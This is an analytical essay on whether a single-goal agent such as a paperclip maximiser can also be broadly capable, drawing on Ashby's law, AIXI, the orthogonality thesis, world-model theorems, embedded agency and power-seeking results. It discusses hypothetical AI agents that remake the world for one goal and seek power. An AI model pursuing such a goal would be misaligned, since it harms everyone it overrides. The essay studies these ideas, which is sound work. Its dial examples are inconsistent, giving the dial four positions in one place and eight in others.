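Each bit of information a controller gathers about the state lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy. In symbols, ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C), where ΔH_closed is the entropy the controller removes when it observes the state, ΔH_open is the most it could remove without observing it, and I(X; C) is the information that the controller C gathers about the state X.

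A dial with four equally likely positions, numbered 0 to 3, has an entropy of 2 bits. The controller can only turn the dial, and each turn is reversible because every starting position leads to a different final position. A turn made without observing the dial removes no entropy, because the four positions remain equally likely. Suppose the controller observes one bit, which is whether the dial is in the lower half (0 or 1) or the upper half (2 or 3). It leaves the dial alone if it is in the lower half and turns it back by two if it is in the upper half. The dial then finishes at 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the controller has removed 1 bit of entropy, exactly as much as it observed. To bring the dial to a single position, it would need to observe the second bit too. If its sensor reports the wrong half one time in ten, the sensor provides only about 0.53 bits of information, and the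 entropy falls by the same amount.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define the "without looking" term as the most uncertainty that one action could remove from *any* starting distribution, because a controller that has looked is acting on a narrower set of possibilities. Suppose a dial is equally likely to be at 0, 1, 2 or 3. One lever sends 0 and 1 to 0 and leaves 2 and 3 where they are. Another sends 2 and 3 to 0, while moving 0 to 1 and 1 to 2. Pulling either lever without looking removes only half a bit. But a controller that first learns which half the dial is in can pull the right lever and finish at 0 every time, so it removes 2 bits with 1 bit of information. The bound allows this because each lever can remove a full bit when the dial is equally likely to start in either of the two positions that the lever merges.

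Actions that merge states also limit this whole line of argument. Pulling the plug empties a bath whether it held two inches of water or twenty, so a single action takes every starting level to the same end without any measurement. The blind term in Touchette and Lloyd's bound is then as large as the original entropy. The drain also breaks the assumption in Ashby's law that one response leads to different outcomes for different disturbances.

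Later versions of the law allow for drains by adding a term for buffering, the passive damping of disturbances. Principia Cybernetica simply subtracts it from the variety that gets through. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) also includes a term for what the regulator doesn't know:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(A|D) − H(A) − B

B is the buffering, H(A) is the variety of the regulator's actions, and H(A|D) is the uncertainty left in its action once we know the disturbance. If an agent has eight possible turns but picks one at random, H(A) and H(A|D) are both 3 bits, so they cancel and the eight responses don't help it. H(A) − H(A|D) is also the information that the action carries about the disturbance, so the inequality has the same form as Touchette and Lloyd's bound, with buffering in place of blind control.

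An agent might need many skills to steer the world into a few states, or it might need only one simple device. The small number of resulting states is therefore poor evidence of how general the agent is.

Using a lot of information doesn't show that an agent is general either. Touchette and Lloyd applied their bound to the logistic map, a one-line equation whose values can vary chaotically. If a controller is limited to chaotic settings of the map, nearby values spread apart, so it has to gather information at every step to keep the spread from growing. In a simulation, they switched on a controller at step 50, and it held the value near 0.7355 until they switched it off at step 150, when the instability returned. The controller follows one rule, which adjusts a parameter in proportion to the distance from the target. It takes in information for as long as it runs, but all it can do is hold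 the value near that target. The link between information and control also extends beyond entropy. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions.

### Whether Ashby's law rules out a paperclip maximiser

In *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, Morari (2026) calls the paperclip maximiser a logical contradiction, arguing that nothing could be clever enough to reshape the world yet narrow enough to care only about paperclips. Morari lists Ashby's law among the argument's foundations in the essay's summary, but never explains how the law leads to the conclusion. The reasoning may be that reshaping a complex world means coping with a huge variety of disturbances, that this takes a matching variety in the agent, and that an agent with one goal lacks that variety.

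The last step doesn't follow, because the law is about the number of responses, not the number of final goals. The agent at the dial has a single goal, position 0, and needs eight responses to achieve it. Giving it a second goal wouldn't give it a ninth response. If a paperclip maximiser succeeded against varied opposition, with no drain to do the work for it, the law would imply that it had a wide range of responses despite its narrow goal.

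Conant and Ashby, whose 1970 paper Morari also cites, make the same separation. They define a good regulator relative to a set G of successful events. In their example of a hunter shooting at a bird, G contains the events in which the shot hits. G stays the same even though the hunter has to allow for the light and the bird's direction.

Most of Morari's essay relies on other arguments. One is that an agent can control a complex world only if it models that world accurately, including itself and whatever it depends on. Such an agent would work out that wrecking those things would defeat its own purposes. Morari calls the resulting concern for surrounding systems "ethical cognition". But this gives a paperclip maximiser a reason to protect only the things its production depends on, which would include power stations but might not include orchids, and only for as long as it depends on them.

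Morari anticipates the reply that the agent could replace its surroundings piece by piece with machinery of its own. Morari answers with Stephen Wolfram's concept of *computational irreducibility*, the idea that for some processes, such as weather and turbulence, you can't find out what will happen any faster than by letting it happen. Morari concludes that no agent could fully absorb its environment, so every agent will remain dependent on it. Yet an agent can depend on something unpredictable without valuing it, and it can often control something without predicting it in detail. For example, nobody can predict every swirl in draining bathwater, but we know where the water will end up. Morari leaves for later work the question of whether such an agent would value its environment for its own sake.

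Another argument is that an agent can't keep a single goal in a complex world. A company that wants profit has to divide the task into cutting costs, improving quality and expanding its market. Any such split ignores some of the ways the parts affect one another, so the departments end up in conflict. Morari argues that any large agent would face such conflicts, and that whatever it used to settle them would be functionally equivalent to ethics. The conflicts are real, but the company can try to settle them by asking which choice makes more profit, and if it does, it still has one final goal. An agent with hundreds of competing subgoals in different fields also seems to have a broad repertoire, so this argument supports the view that a single goal and generality are compatible.

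Morari also considers a sociopathic chief executive who understands other people very well but uses that understanding only for personal advancement. Morari accepts that this works for a while but predicts eventual collapse, as at Enron, WeWork and Theranos. Three examples of collapse don't show how often such executives avoid it. Even if the pattern holds, it limits how long they stay in power without making them any less skilled.

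*Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* takes the more modest position that an agent's final goal could be arbitrary, but the way it pursues that goal probably couldn't be just as free of moral considerations. If so, a paperclip maximiser might refuse to use some of its abilities, but it would still have them.

### AIXI, an agent with one objective

A more direct way to show that an agent can have both a fixed goal and broad intelligence is to describe one that does. The orthogonality thesis, which Müller and Cannon doubt, implies that such agents are possible. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* also describes a strong form, which adds that pursuing a goal involves no difficulty for an intelligent agent beyond computing how to achieve it.

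Yudkowsky imagines an alien who credibly offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips, because we'd use the same metallurgy and logistics we use for other goods. If we could apply those skills to paperclips because we wanted money, it's hard to see why an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake couldn't do the same.

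Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis in *General purpose intelligence*. He uses AIXI, a mathematical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, to argue that superintelligent agents with more or less arbitrary goals can exist. He also argues that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with any goal, and he extends this claim to the superintelligences humans might build.

At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced its experience so far and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights, assuming it will choose its later actions in the same way. It drops any program whose predictions fail, so its model of the world can change completely while its objective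 stays the same.

Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence. An agent π scores

Υ(π) = sum over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. Suppose there were just two environments, with shortest programs of 1 and 3 bits, which give them weights of 1/2 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other gets 0.5 overall. A generalist that scores 0.9 in both gets about 0.56, so the measure gives credit for breadth, even though simpler environments count for more.

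AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure because it is defined to maximise the same weighted sum, so the score isn't independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. But AIXI does show that pursuing one unchanging objective is compatible with being able to learn about an enormous range of environments. Its generality lies mainly in its capacity to learn. It can't play chess when it starts, because it has never encountered a chessboard, but it gains abilities through experience.

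Reward is arguably not a narrow goal, because it could come from chess in one environment and from chemistry in another. Armstrong would reply that the machinery works for any utility function. We could replace the reward with a count of the paperclips AIXI observes and leave the learning part unchanged. The new agent would do badly on Legg and Hutter's measure because it would ignore any reward that wasn't paperclips, but that low score would reflect what it wants, not what it can learn. If we offered it a thousand paperclips for every game of chess it won, it would have a reason to learn chess, just as the alien gave us a reason to make paperclips.

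A more serious objection is that no computer could run AIXI, because no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually produce an output and which will run forever. AIXI-tl, the bounded version, runs only programs up to length l, each for t steps. It is computable, but each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, and if l is 1,000 bits, 2^l is about 10³⁰¹. So neither agent shows that a machine of realistic size could combine one goal with such breadth.

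Armstrong tries to close the gap with a thought experiment. In it, an AIXI-like agent with unlimited computing power must design an agent that could exist in our world and would pursue its goal as effectively as possible. Whatever it designed would be a possible agent, even if no human could build it. But the most effective agent of feasible size need not be general. For an easy goal, it might be something like a drain. The thought experiment supports generality only for goals that require many different skills, and Ashby's law is a reason to think that filling a resistant world with paperclips is one of them.

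*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* also objects that Armstrong argues only against an unnecessarily strong view, that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. Rejecting that view leaves open how likely each goal is. But even one counterexample, however unlikely, would refute the claim that a single-goal agent *cannot* be broadly intelligent.

### Giving the same agent a different goal

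Even if a capable agent can exist for every goal, it doesn't follow that any one agent could pursue them all. *Orthogonality is expensive* calls the claim that such agents can exist "orthogonality in design", and uses "orthogonality at runtime" for a single system that can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. A comment on *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that the usual orthogonality thesis is only that, for any goal, there is a possible AGI that will try to achieve it.

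Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small target set from anywhere in a larger region, despite disturbances on the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an example. Making the ball settle somewhere else would require reshaping the valley, but if a robot keeps its goal in memory, changing a few bits would make it pursue a different goal. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a very small change gives it a new target and leaves it an optimising system.

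Retargetability is a good argument that a narrow goal can leave an agent's abilities intact. Suppose changing a few bits turned a robot that makes paperclips into one that makes vaccines. Those few bits couldn't have supplied the necessary biochemistry, so the robot must already have known it, or been able to learn it, while it was making paperclips.

Ashby's illustration of requisite variety shows how the same responses can serve different targets. In a table of letters, an opponent D picks a row, then the regulator R picks a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome.

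| D's choice | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always get outcome *a* by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. To get *b*, R answers 1 with α, 2 with γ and 3 with β. R needs a new rule for choosing among the responses, but the same three responses are enough. In the passage quoted in *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety*, Ashby calls R's position "peculiarly favourable". One can easily draw up a table in which R can force only one outcome.

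A system can also be retargetable but narrow. We can change a thermostat's target from 18°C to 21°C, but the target is always a temperature. Generality depends on how wide a range of goals a system can take. Some writers call an AI *goal-complete* if it can accept any goal as input and act effectively to achieve it. The term is modelled on Turing-completeness, a computer's ability to run any program. The arcade game Breakout originally ran on circuits designed for it alone, whereas later games could share a general-purpose processor. Similarly, a goal-complete AI could use the same machinery for every goal.

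One objection appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible objective function. On this view, most goals are arbitrary specifications of where each atom should be, and a superintelligence would do no better at these, on average, than an agent acting at random. But the theorem is about searching for the best point of an unknown function, whereas a goal-complete agent knows its goal and can know how its actions affect the world. If the only goals are to have a light switch on or off, an agent that understands the switch succeeds every time, while one that flips a coin succeeds half the time. The objection does show that "effectively" needs a standard. Since no agent can place every atom in the universe, it makes sense to judge an agent against the best any agent could do.

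A paperclip maximiser wouldn't be goal-complete in its behaviour, because it would reject most of the goals we gave it. But it might still need a part that is nearly goal-complete. To make paperclips on a large scale, it would have to set itself goals such as draining a flooded mine or winning a lawsuit, and it couldn't list them all in advance. *Orthogonality is expensive* finds a clean separation between goals and intelligence in model-based planning, where the world model, planner and reward function are distinct parts. One could presumably replace such an agent's reward function and keep the rest. If training had mixed an agent's goal into everything it knew, changing the goal might be much harder.

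### What an agent's competence reveals about its knowledge

An agent with an accurate model of how its world works can in principle plan for goals it has never pursued. The question is when success requires such a model. Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must follow a deterministic policy. That policy could consist of taking the same action in every state, so even an agent that ignores the state of its environment could count as a model of it.

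Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result for agents that can pursue many goals. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal made up of subgoals to achieve in order. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ achieves every goal up to depth n with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

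Their theorem is that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can recover each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a transition has a 50% chance of happening, and the agent does at least half as well as the best possible agent on every goal with up to 101 subgoals. We can then estimate that chance from the agent's choices to within 10 percentage points. Estimating it to within 1 point would require goals with up to 10,001 subgoals.

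In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Imagine a button that opens a door 30% of the time. We ask the agent to press it ten times and give it a choice of two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. An optimal agent chooses "more than r" when r is 2 or lower and "at most r" when r is 3 or higher, because the median number of openings is three. We can therefore estimate how often the button works from the value of r at which the agent switches. Repeating this for every action and state lets us reconstruct the agent's environment from its choices.

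Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that can't fully observe their environment, provided they fail less than half the time relative to the best possible agent. It also shows that, for deterministic agents in fully observed environments, goals with only two alternatives are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent must be good at. The result for partial observation requires goals to be stated in terms of the true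 state of the world. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an agent that can't tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing how the world works.

These theorems show that if an agent is general, it has a world model. An agent with only one goal doesn't meet their conditions, and Richens and colleagues say that determining the whole environment requires the optimal policy for multiple goals. They also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach on its next step, nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not the probability that it will.

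Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much the policy of an agent with one goal reveals about its environment. The agent maximises a reward that depends on the state, and an observer initially treats all possible environments as equally likely. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that pick one action in each state. Relabelling the actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

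With 20 states and 5 actions, as in the experiments by Richens and colleagues, an optimal policy contains about 46 bits of information about the environment. A full description of the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities. The 46-bit figure is the same for every reward function that varies between states, so an optimal policy for making paperclips contains as much information about the world as one for curing malaria.

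These 46 bits measure what an observer learns from the policy, which may be much less than the agent knows. A chess player who always opens with the same move might know forty others. So Harwood and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for one goal in one environment without a full world model, but not that agents with one goal always lack such a model. A paperclip maximiser that set itself many subgoals might come close to meeting the conditions of the theorem by Richens and colleagues if those subgoals were varied enough.

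An agent with one goal could also have to learn a great deal if its environment changes. Richens and colleagues describe an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The agent needs this broad knowledge to cope with varied conditions, even if it has only one goal. Richens and colleagues add that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

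The theorem about many goals also assumes that every state remains reachable from every other. The proof relies on this because the agent has to return to the same state to repeat a trial. Checkmate violates the assumption, as does any other action that makes part of the world permanently unreachable. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the irreversible losses of options that the option-loss argument starts from.

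## The case that agent and world cannot be fully separated

The best objection to separating the state of the world from the state of the agent is that the agent is part of the world, so an optimiser that steers the world into fewer states may also limit what it can do itself. Checkmate is irreversible, but it happens on the board and leaves the player unchanged. A robot that melts down scrap for paperclips, however, could melt down its own arm, which would leave it with fewer skills as well as fewer possible futures.

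### Agents made of the same parts as the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game that he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head. Nothing in the game can alter his brain, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, and she is smaller than her environment. She can reason about and improve herself, and her parts are similar to those of everything around her.

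Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei *dualistic*, and AIXI is their main example. This weakens one argument that a single goal is compatible with generality. Whatever AIXI does, it keeps its enormous capacity to learn, partly because its definition puts it outside the world, where its actions can't damage it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI also can't consider an environment that contains a second AIXI, because no computer could simulate one. A machine running an approximation of AIXI would be in Emmy's position, and could drop a weight on its own memory.

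A physical agent also has a limited number of internal states. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models an agent as a process running within its environment, and shows that this number limits the agent's capacity. An agent with four internal states can remember at most 2 bits about its past. If it loses three of those states, it can't remember anything.

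Being part of the world can also help an agent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Robust Delegation* (2018) notes that an agent made of parts can improve itself by making tools, building successors or learning. Pursuing a goal can therefore change an embedded agent, but embeddedness alone doesn't determine whether the change makes it narrower or broader.

### Where the narrowing falls

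Suppose an agent has four possible states: it can play chess, cook, do both or do neither. The rest of the world also has four possible states: the agent's room contains a chess set, a kitchen, both or neither. Together, the agent and the rest of the world have 16 possible states.

Take two target sets of four states each. In the first, the room is empty and the agent may have any skills. In the second, the agent has no skills and the room may contain anything. Each set contains a quarter of the possible states, so reaching either counts as 2 bits of optimisation. In both cases the agent can't currently play chess or cook, but only the second target restricts the agent itself. An agent in the empty room may still know how to cook, which we could test by putting it in a kitchen.

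There are other ways to choose four states out of 16. If every state in the target is equally likely, the 2 bits always divide into what comes off the agent, what comes off the surroundings, and what ties the two together:

| Target set | Bits off the agent | Bits off the surroundings | Bits tying them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, any skills | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| No skills, any room | 2 | 0 | 0 |
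| No cooking skill and no kitchen | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Skills exactly match the room | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, the agent could have any of the four sets of skills and the room could be in any of its four states, but you can work out either one from the other. One way to reach that target is for the agent to learn the skills needed in the room and drop the rest, which takes learning capacity. The measure of optimisation gives all four rows the same score.

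Restricting the agent isn't always bad for it, either. A target that required the agent to have both skills, whatever the room contained, would also narrow the agent by 2 bits, but would leave it with the largest possible repertoire. A school that makes sure every pupil can read narrows its pupils in this sense. If the agent had to stay in exactly that state forever, though, it would keep its full repertoire but lose its capacity to learn anything else.

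Still, the objection has some force when optimisation is extreme. Suppose the surroundings have 2³⁰ states and the agent has 2¹⁰. Up to 30 bits of narrowing can come entirely from the surroundings, leaving the agent unrestricted. Past 30 bits, the target contains fewer states than the agent has, so the agent can't keep all of its states. An optimiser whose goal specified every detail of everything would eventually have to fix its own details too. Most goals, including Deep Blue's, are far less demanding.

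### The maximiser that becomes paperclips

A paperclip maximiser might have a goal of the demanding kind. Suppose it has turned everything it can reach into paperclips except the steel in its own body. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it has a reason to convert itself too. Afterwards it would have no repertoire and no learning capacity. The option-loss argument is missing the premise that closing off futures in pursuit of a goal also makes the agent lose skills, and in this case that premise is true.

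*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent's sensors, actuators and policy (the rule by which it picks actions) as part of the environment's state. An agent is *sensitive* to a feature of the world if that feature can change any of the three. In a *terminal state*, all three have stopped working, so every action leads to the same result and the agent has zero empowerment. The paperclip maximiser deliberately enters a terminal state. In a milder case, a simulated agent's eyesight fades unless it keeps collecting some resource.

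We can use sensitivity to check whether a change in the world has also changed the agent. Melting down a robot's arm alters its actuators, but the final position on a chessboard doesn't alter the winner's eyes, hands or way of choosing moves. So an embedded agent still has a state of its own that we can compare before and after a change, and whether a given side effect of its goals alters that state is a factual question.

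The paperclip maximiser destroys itself because its goal covers everything, including the agent. An agent that wanted only a million paperclips in a warehouse could steer the world into a very small set of states and remain intact. Even the maximiser needs its skills until the end, since it has to turn the rest of the world into paperclips before itself.

The maximiser might never reach the last step, converting itself into paperclips. Suppose it weighs a tonne and a paperclip weighs a gram, so that doing so would yield a million more paperclips. Suppose it also has a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as in Häggström's example, which rust, thieves or a rival might destroy. A million is one part in 10¹¹ of the heap, so staying intact is the better bet if it has more than a one in a hundred billion chance of saving the heap. This argument doesn't apply to a maximiser that is certain nothing could threaten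 its paperclips, or to one that doesn't care what happens to them after a certain date.

Christov-Moore and colleagues go further and argue that being a vulnerable part of the world makes an agent *more* general. An agent that must avoid terminal states for a long time in a world full of surprises needs to keep many futures reachable, which requires rich causal models that carry over from one situation to another. They outline how to test this proposal, which assumes an agent that tries to keep itself going. A paperclip maximiser would do so only in order to make paperclips, though this may make little difference to its behaviour for most of its existence.

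### Abilities as relations, and the problem of tools

A different challenge is that abilities may not belong to agents in the first place. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word *affordance* for what an environment offers an animal. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, he explains that a flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting. But knee height is different for a child and an adult, and the surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. He concludes that an affordance "points both ways, to the environment and to the observer".

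Gibson's followers disagree about what that means. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some take affordances to be dispositions of objects, while others, including Anthony Chemero, take them to be relations between animals and features of their environments. On the first view, an affordance belongs to the world, while on the second it belongs to neither the animal nor the world alone. If we also treat abilities as relations, a child's ability to sit on a stool is a fact about the child and the stool together, and if that ability disappears, it may seem meaningless to ask which of them lost it.

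The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this by classifying a trail's walkability as an affordance and the ability to walk as a power of the agent. But even someone who treats both as relations between agent and world can ask which of the two changed. If I used to be taller than my brother and no longer am, he may have grown or I may have shrunk, and we can find out by measuring. If a child could climb onto a stool yesterday and can't today, we can bring back yesterday's stool and see whether the child can climb onto it.

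The relational view is right that whether an agent's repertoire has shrunk can depend on how we describe the task. A girl who has outgrown her tricycle can no longer ride it, and since the tricycle is the same, the change is in her. Her repertoire has shrunk if the task is "ride this tricycle", but not if it is "ride a tricycle that fits". Most people would choose the second description, but no fact about the girl or the tricycle requires them to.

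In another chapter, *The Meaningful Environment*, Gibson describes a tool in use as an extension of the hand, almost a part of the user's body, and therefore no longer part of the user's environment. Someone cutting with scissors can feel the blades cut, but once she puts them down, they are just another object in her environment. Gibson infers that the boundary between animal and environment isn't fixed at the skin and can shift.

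Suppose a violinist's only violin burns. With a borrowed violin, she would play as well as before, or nearly, once she got used to it. If only her body counts as the agent, she has lost an opportunity to play. If the violin was part of her, she has lost a skill, and lending her another is a kind of repair. People who hold these two views agree about what happened and what would happen next, and disagree only about whether to count the loss as a change in the agent or in the world.

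Comparing an agent with its earlier self requires a fixed boundary. Gibson's own boundary shifts, so the violinist would lose her skill every time she put the violin in its case. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a review of AI agents that act through real or simulated bodies, counts hand-held tools as part of the agent's embodiment, along with its sensors and motors, and the objects it handles as part of the environment. When a robot drives in a screw, the screwdriver is part of the agent and the screw is part of the environment. On the same scheme, a coding agent is a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) in its *harness*, the software that runs it, with no body. Deleting the harness would therefore remove some of the agent's skills, while deleting the files it was working on would remove an opportunity. This holds even if the model runs on a server in another country.

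It can also be unclear whether a computer is part of the person using it. In his foreword to Andy Clark's *Supersizing the Mind*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes using his iPhone to work out tips, settle arguments and plan the coming months. He writes that if Clark is right, the phone is already part of his mind. Losing the phone would then take away some of his ability to do arithmetic, whereas on the more usual view he would keep that ability and lose only a tool.

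I don't think there is a single correct answer here, and exam boards seem to manage without one.

Some examiners allow calculators because they want to know what a person with a calculator can do, and others forbid them because they want to test mental arithmetic. Either rule is fine as long as an examiner comparing this year's candidates with last year's uses the same rule for both.

The option-loss argument can go wrong in this way. If we draw the agent's boundary widely enough to include the chessboard, checkmate does narrow the agent. But that agent is the player plus the board, and the conclusion doesn't apply to the player alone, who can get up and start a game at the next table. A wide boundary can also support the opposing view. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that an agent's self may come to include whatever reliably coordinates with it, even other agents. By that standard,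 an optimiser that brought more of the world under its control would be growing.

### Plasticity as the mirror of empowerment

Even with the boundary fixed, agent and world go on shaping each other. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure this influence in both directions. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns: the agent emits an action, the environment emits an observation, and each may depend on everything so far. Empowerment concerns the information that runs from actions to observations, and *plasticity* is the information that runs the other way. For one agent in one environment, over a chosen stretch of time, it is

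plasticity = sum over actions Aᵢ of [H(Aᵢ | past) − H(Aᵢ | past, observations)]

Here H is uncertainty in bits, "past" means the agent's earlier actions and anything it saw before the stretch began, and "observations" means what it has seen during the stretch. Each term measures how much knowing what the agent saw helps us predict what it does. For a set of environments, we take the highest value among them.

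Suppose the environment shows an agent ten fair coin tosses, and after each one the agent raises its left hand for heads or its right for tails. Each toss removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the next action, so the agent's plasticity is 10 bits. An agent that always raises its left hand has zero plasticity, and so does one that ignores the tosses and flips its own coin to choose a hand, even though its actions are unpredictable.

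Abel and colleagues then prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. The proof is short because the model defines both sides in the same way. The agent's actions are the environment's observations, so swapping the labels turns the agent into an environment and its plasticity into empowerment. In the example, the coins have 10 bits of control over the agent's hands. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. This symmetry also means that the mathematics requires a boundary between agent and environment but doesn't determine where it lies or which side is the agent.

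Their second result is a tension between the agent's *own* plasticity and empowerment. Over matching stretches of time, the information that flows from actions to observations and the information that flows from observations to actions add up to the total information the two sequences share, which can't exceed what either sequence could carry. With ten binary actions and ten binary observations, the limit is 10 bits, so an agent with 7 bits of empowerment can have at most 3 bits of plasticity.

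They illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing, and a coin toss decides whether the light is on. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely. If there are five rooms, the middle lever works half the time. The mouse's plasticity can be highest on the left and its empowerment highest on the right. If the coin's odds slowly change, a mouse that never leaves the rightmost room can't find out.

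The mouse in the right-hand room has lost a source of evidence, but it may still be able to learn as quickly as ever. We could check by moving it to the left-hand room. So this case may not support the option-loss argument, even though more control seems to mean less learning.

Plasticity in this sense also differs from the capacity to learn. The agent that copies coin tosses follows one fixed rule and never acquires a skill, yet it has the highest plasticity possible for an agent with two actions. Abel and colleagues use this kind of agent, which mirrors back whatever it sees, to prove that the maximum can be reached. Someone who spends the afternoon silently reading a manual may learn a great deal, even though the reading has no effect on what she does until the evening. In a deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity because its own past actions already determine what it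 will see. A student could therefore master chess against a program that always gave the same reply to the same moves and still have zero plasticity.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose to measure behaviour, and they suggest variants that would instead track how observations change an agent's policy or internal state. Those variants would come closer to measuring learning, though a change in internal state isn't necessarily an improvement. In machine learning, "plasticity" more often means a neural network's ability to keep learning.

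In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) test agents that maximise plasticity. In an environment with two states and two actions, their method converged to a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity per step, out of a possible 1, and no empowerment. They also built a grid with two rooms. The agent could move freely in one, but every action in the other sent it to a random square. The agent went to the random room, where it always had something new to react to but could learn nothing useful.

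The tension doesn't show that steering the world towards a small target makes an agent less plastic, either. Suppose the dial from Ashby's law, with its eight equally likely positions, wraps round from 0 to 7. An agent that sees the position and always turns the dial back to 0 is a perfect optimiser. Its turn depends entirely on what it saw, so its plasticity is 3 bits. But the dial always ends at 0, so the final position carries no information about which turn the agent made, and the empowerment of its actual behaviour is zero. An agent that turned the dial at random would have 3 bits of empowerment and no plasticity, and would hit the target one time in eight.

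Empowerment usually measures what an agent *could* do across all the ways it might behave, and by that standard the perfect optimiser still has 3 bits. The theorem instead concerns one particular agent's behaviour in one environment. It also sets only an upper limit. A rock has neither plasticity nor empowerment, and an agent well below the limit can gain either without losing any of the other.

It does follow that an agent whose actions fully determine everything it sees over some period gets no new information from the world during that period. An optimiser that remade all of its surroundings might reach this point and then fail to notice that something had changed. But the limit applies only when the agent observes and acts over the same period, so the mouse can watch the light in the left-hand room all morning and work the lever in the right-hand room all afternoon.

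## Which options the theorems about power measure

The trade-off between plasticity and empowerment concerns how an agent behaves over some period, whereas most formal measures of options concern what an agent could do from a given state. The two best-known measures, POWER and empowerment, don't depend on how skilled the agent is.

### POWER and the perfect agent inside it

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They work with Markov decision processes, models in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. A reward function R gives each state a number, and a policy picks an action in each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, and a reward two steps away for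 81%. If V*(R, s) is the total discounted reward that the best possible policy would collect from state s, then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over reward functions R of [V*(R, s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change the reward it gets there. The factor at the front turns the discounted total into an average per step. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step after the current one gives a discounted total of 9, which the factor of 1/9 turns into 1.

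POWER is a version of environment option value in which the goals are reward functions, so it also depends on how the goals are weighted. If all the weight goes to a reward function that rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER, even though an agent can never leave it.

The asterisk in V* means that the formula uses the best policy that exists for each reward function, whether or not any agent knows it. A beginner and a grandmaster in the same chess position therefore have the same POWER, so a fall in POWER can't show a fall in skill. It can show damage to the agent's body if the description of the state includes the body, because a robot with one arm is then in a different state from a robot with two.

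Turner and colleagues point out that this can give strange results. Some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they define a variant that replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, an agent chooses between two rooms. The left room leads to two end states and the right room to three, but two of those three are almost impossible to find because each requires one particular action out of 10^(10^10).

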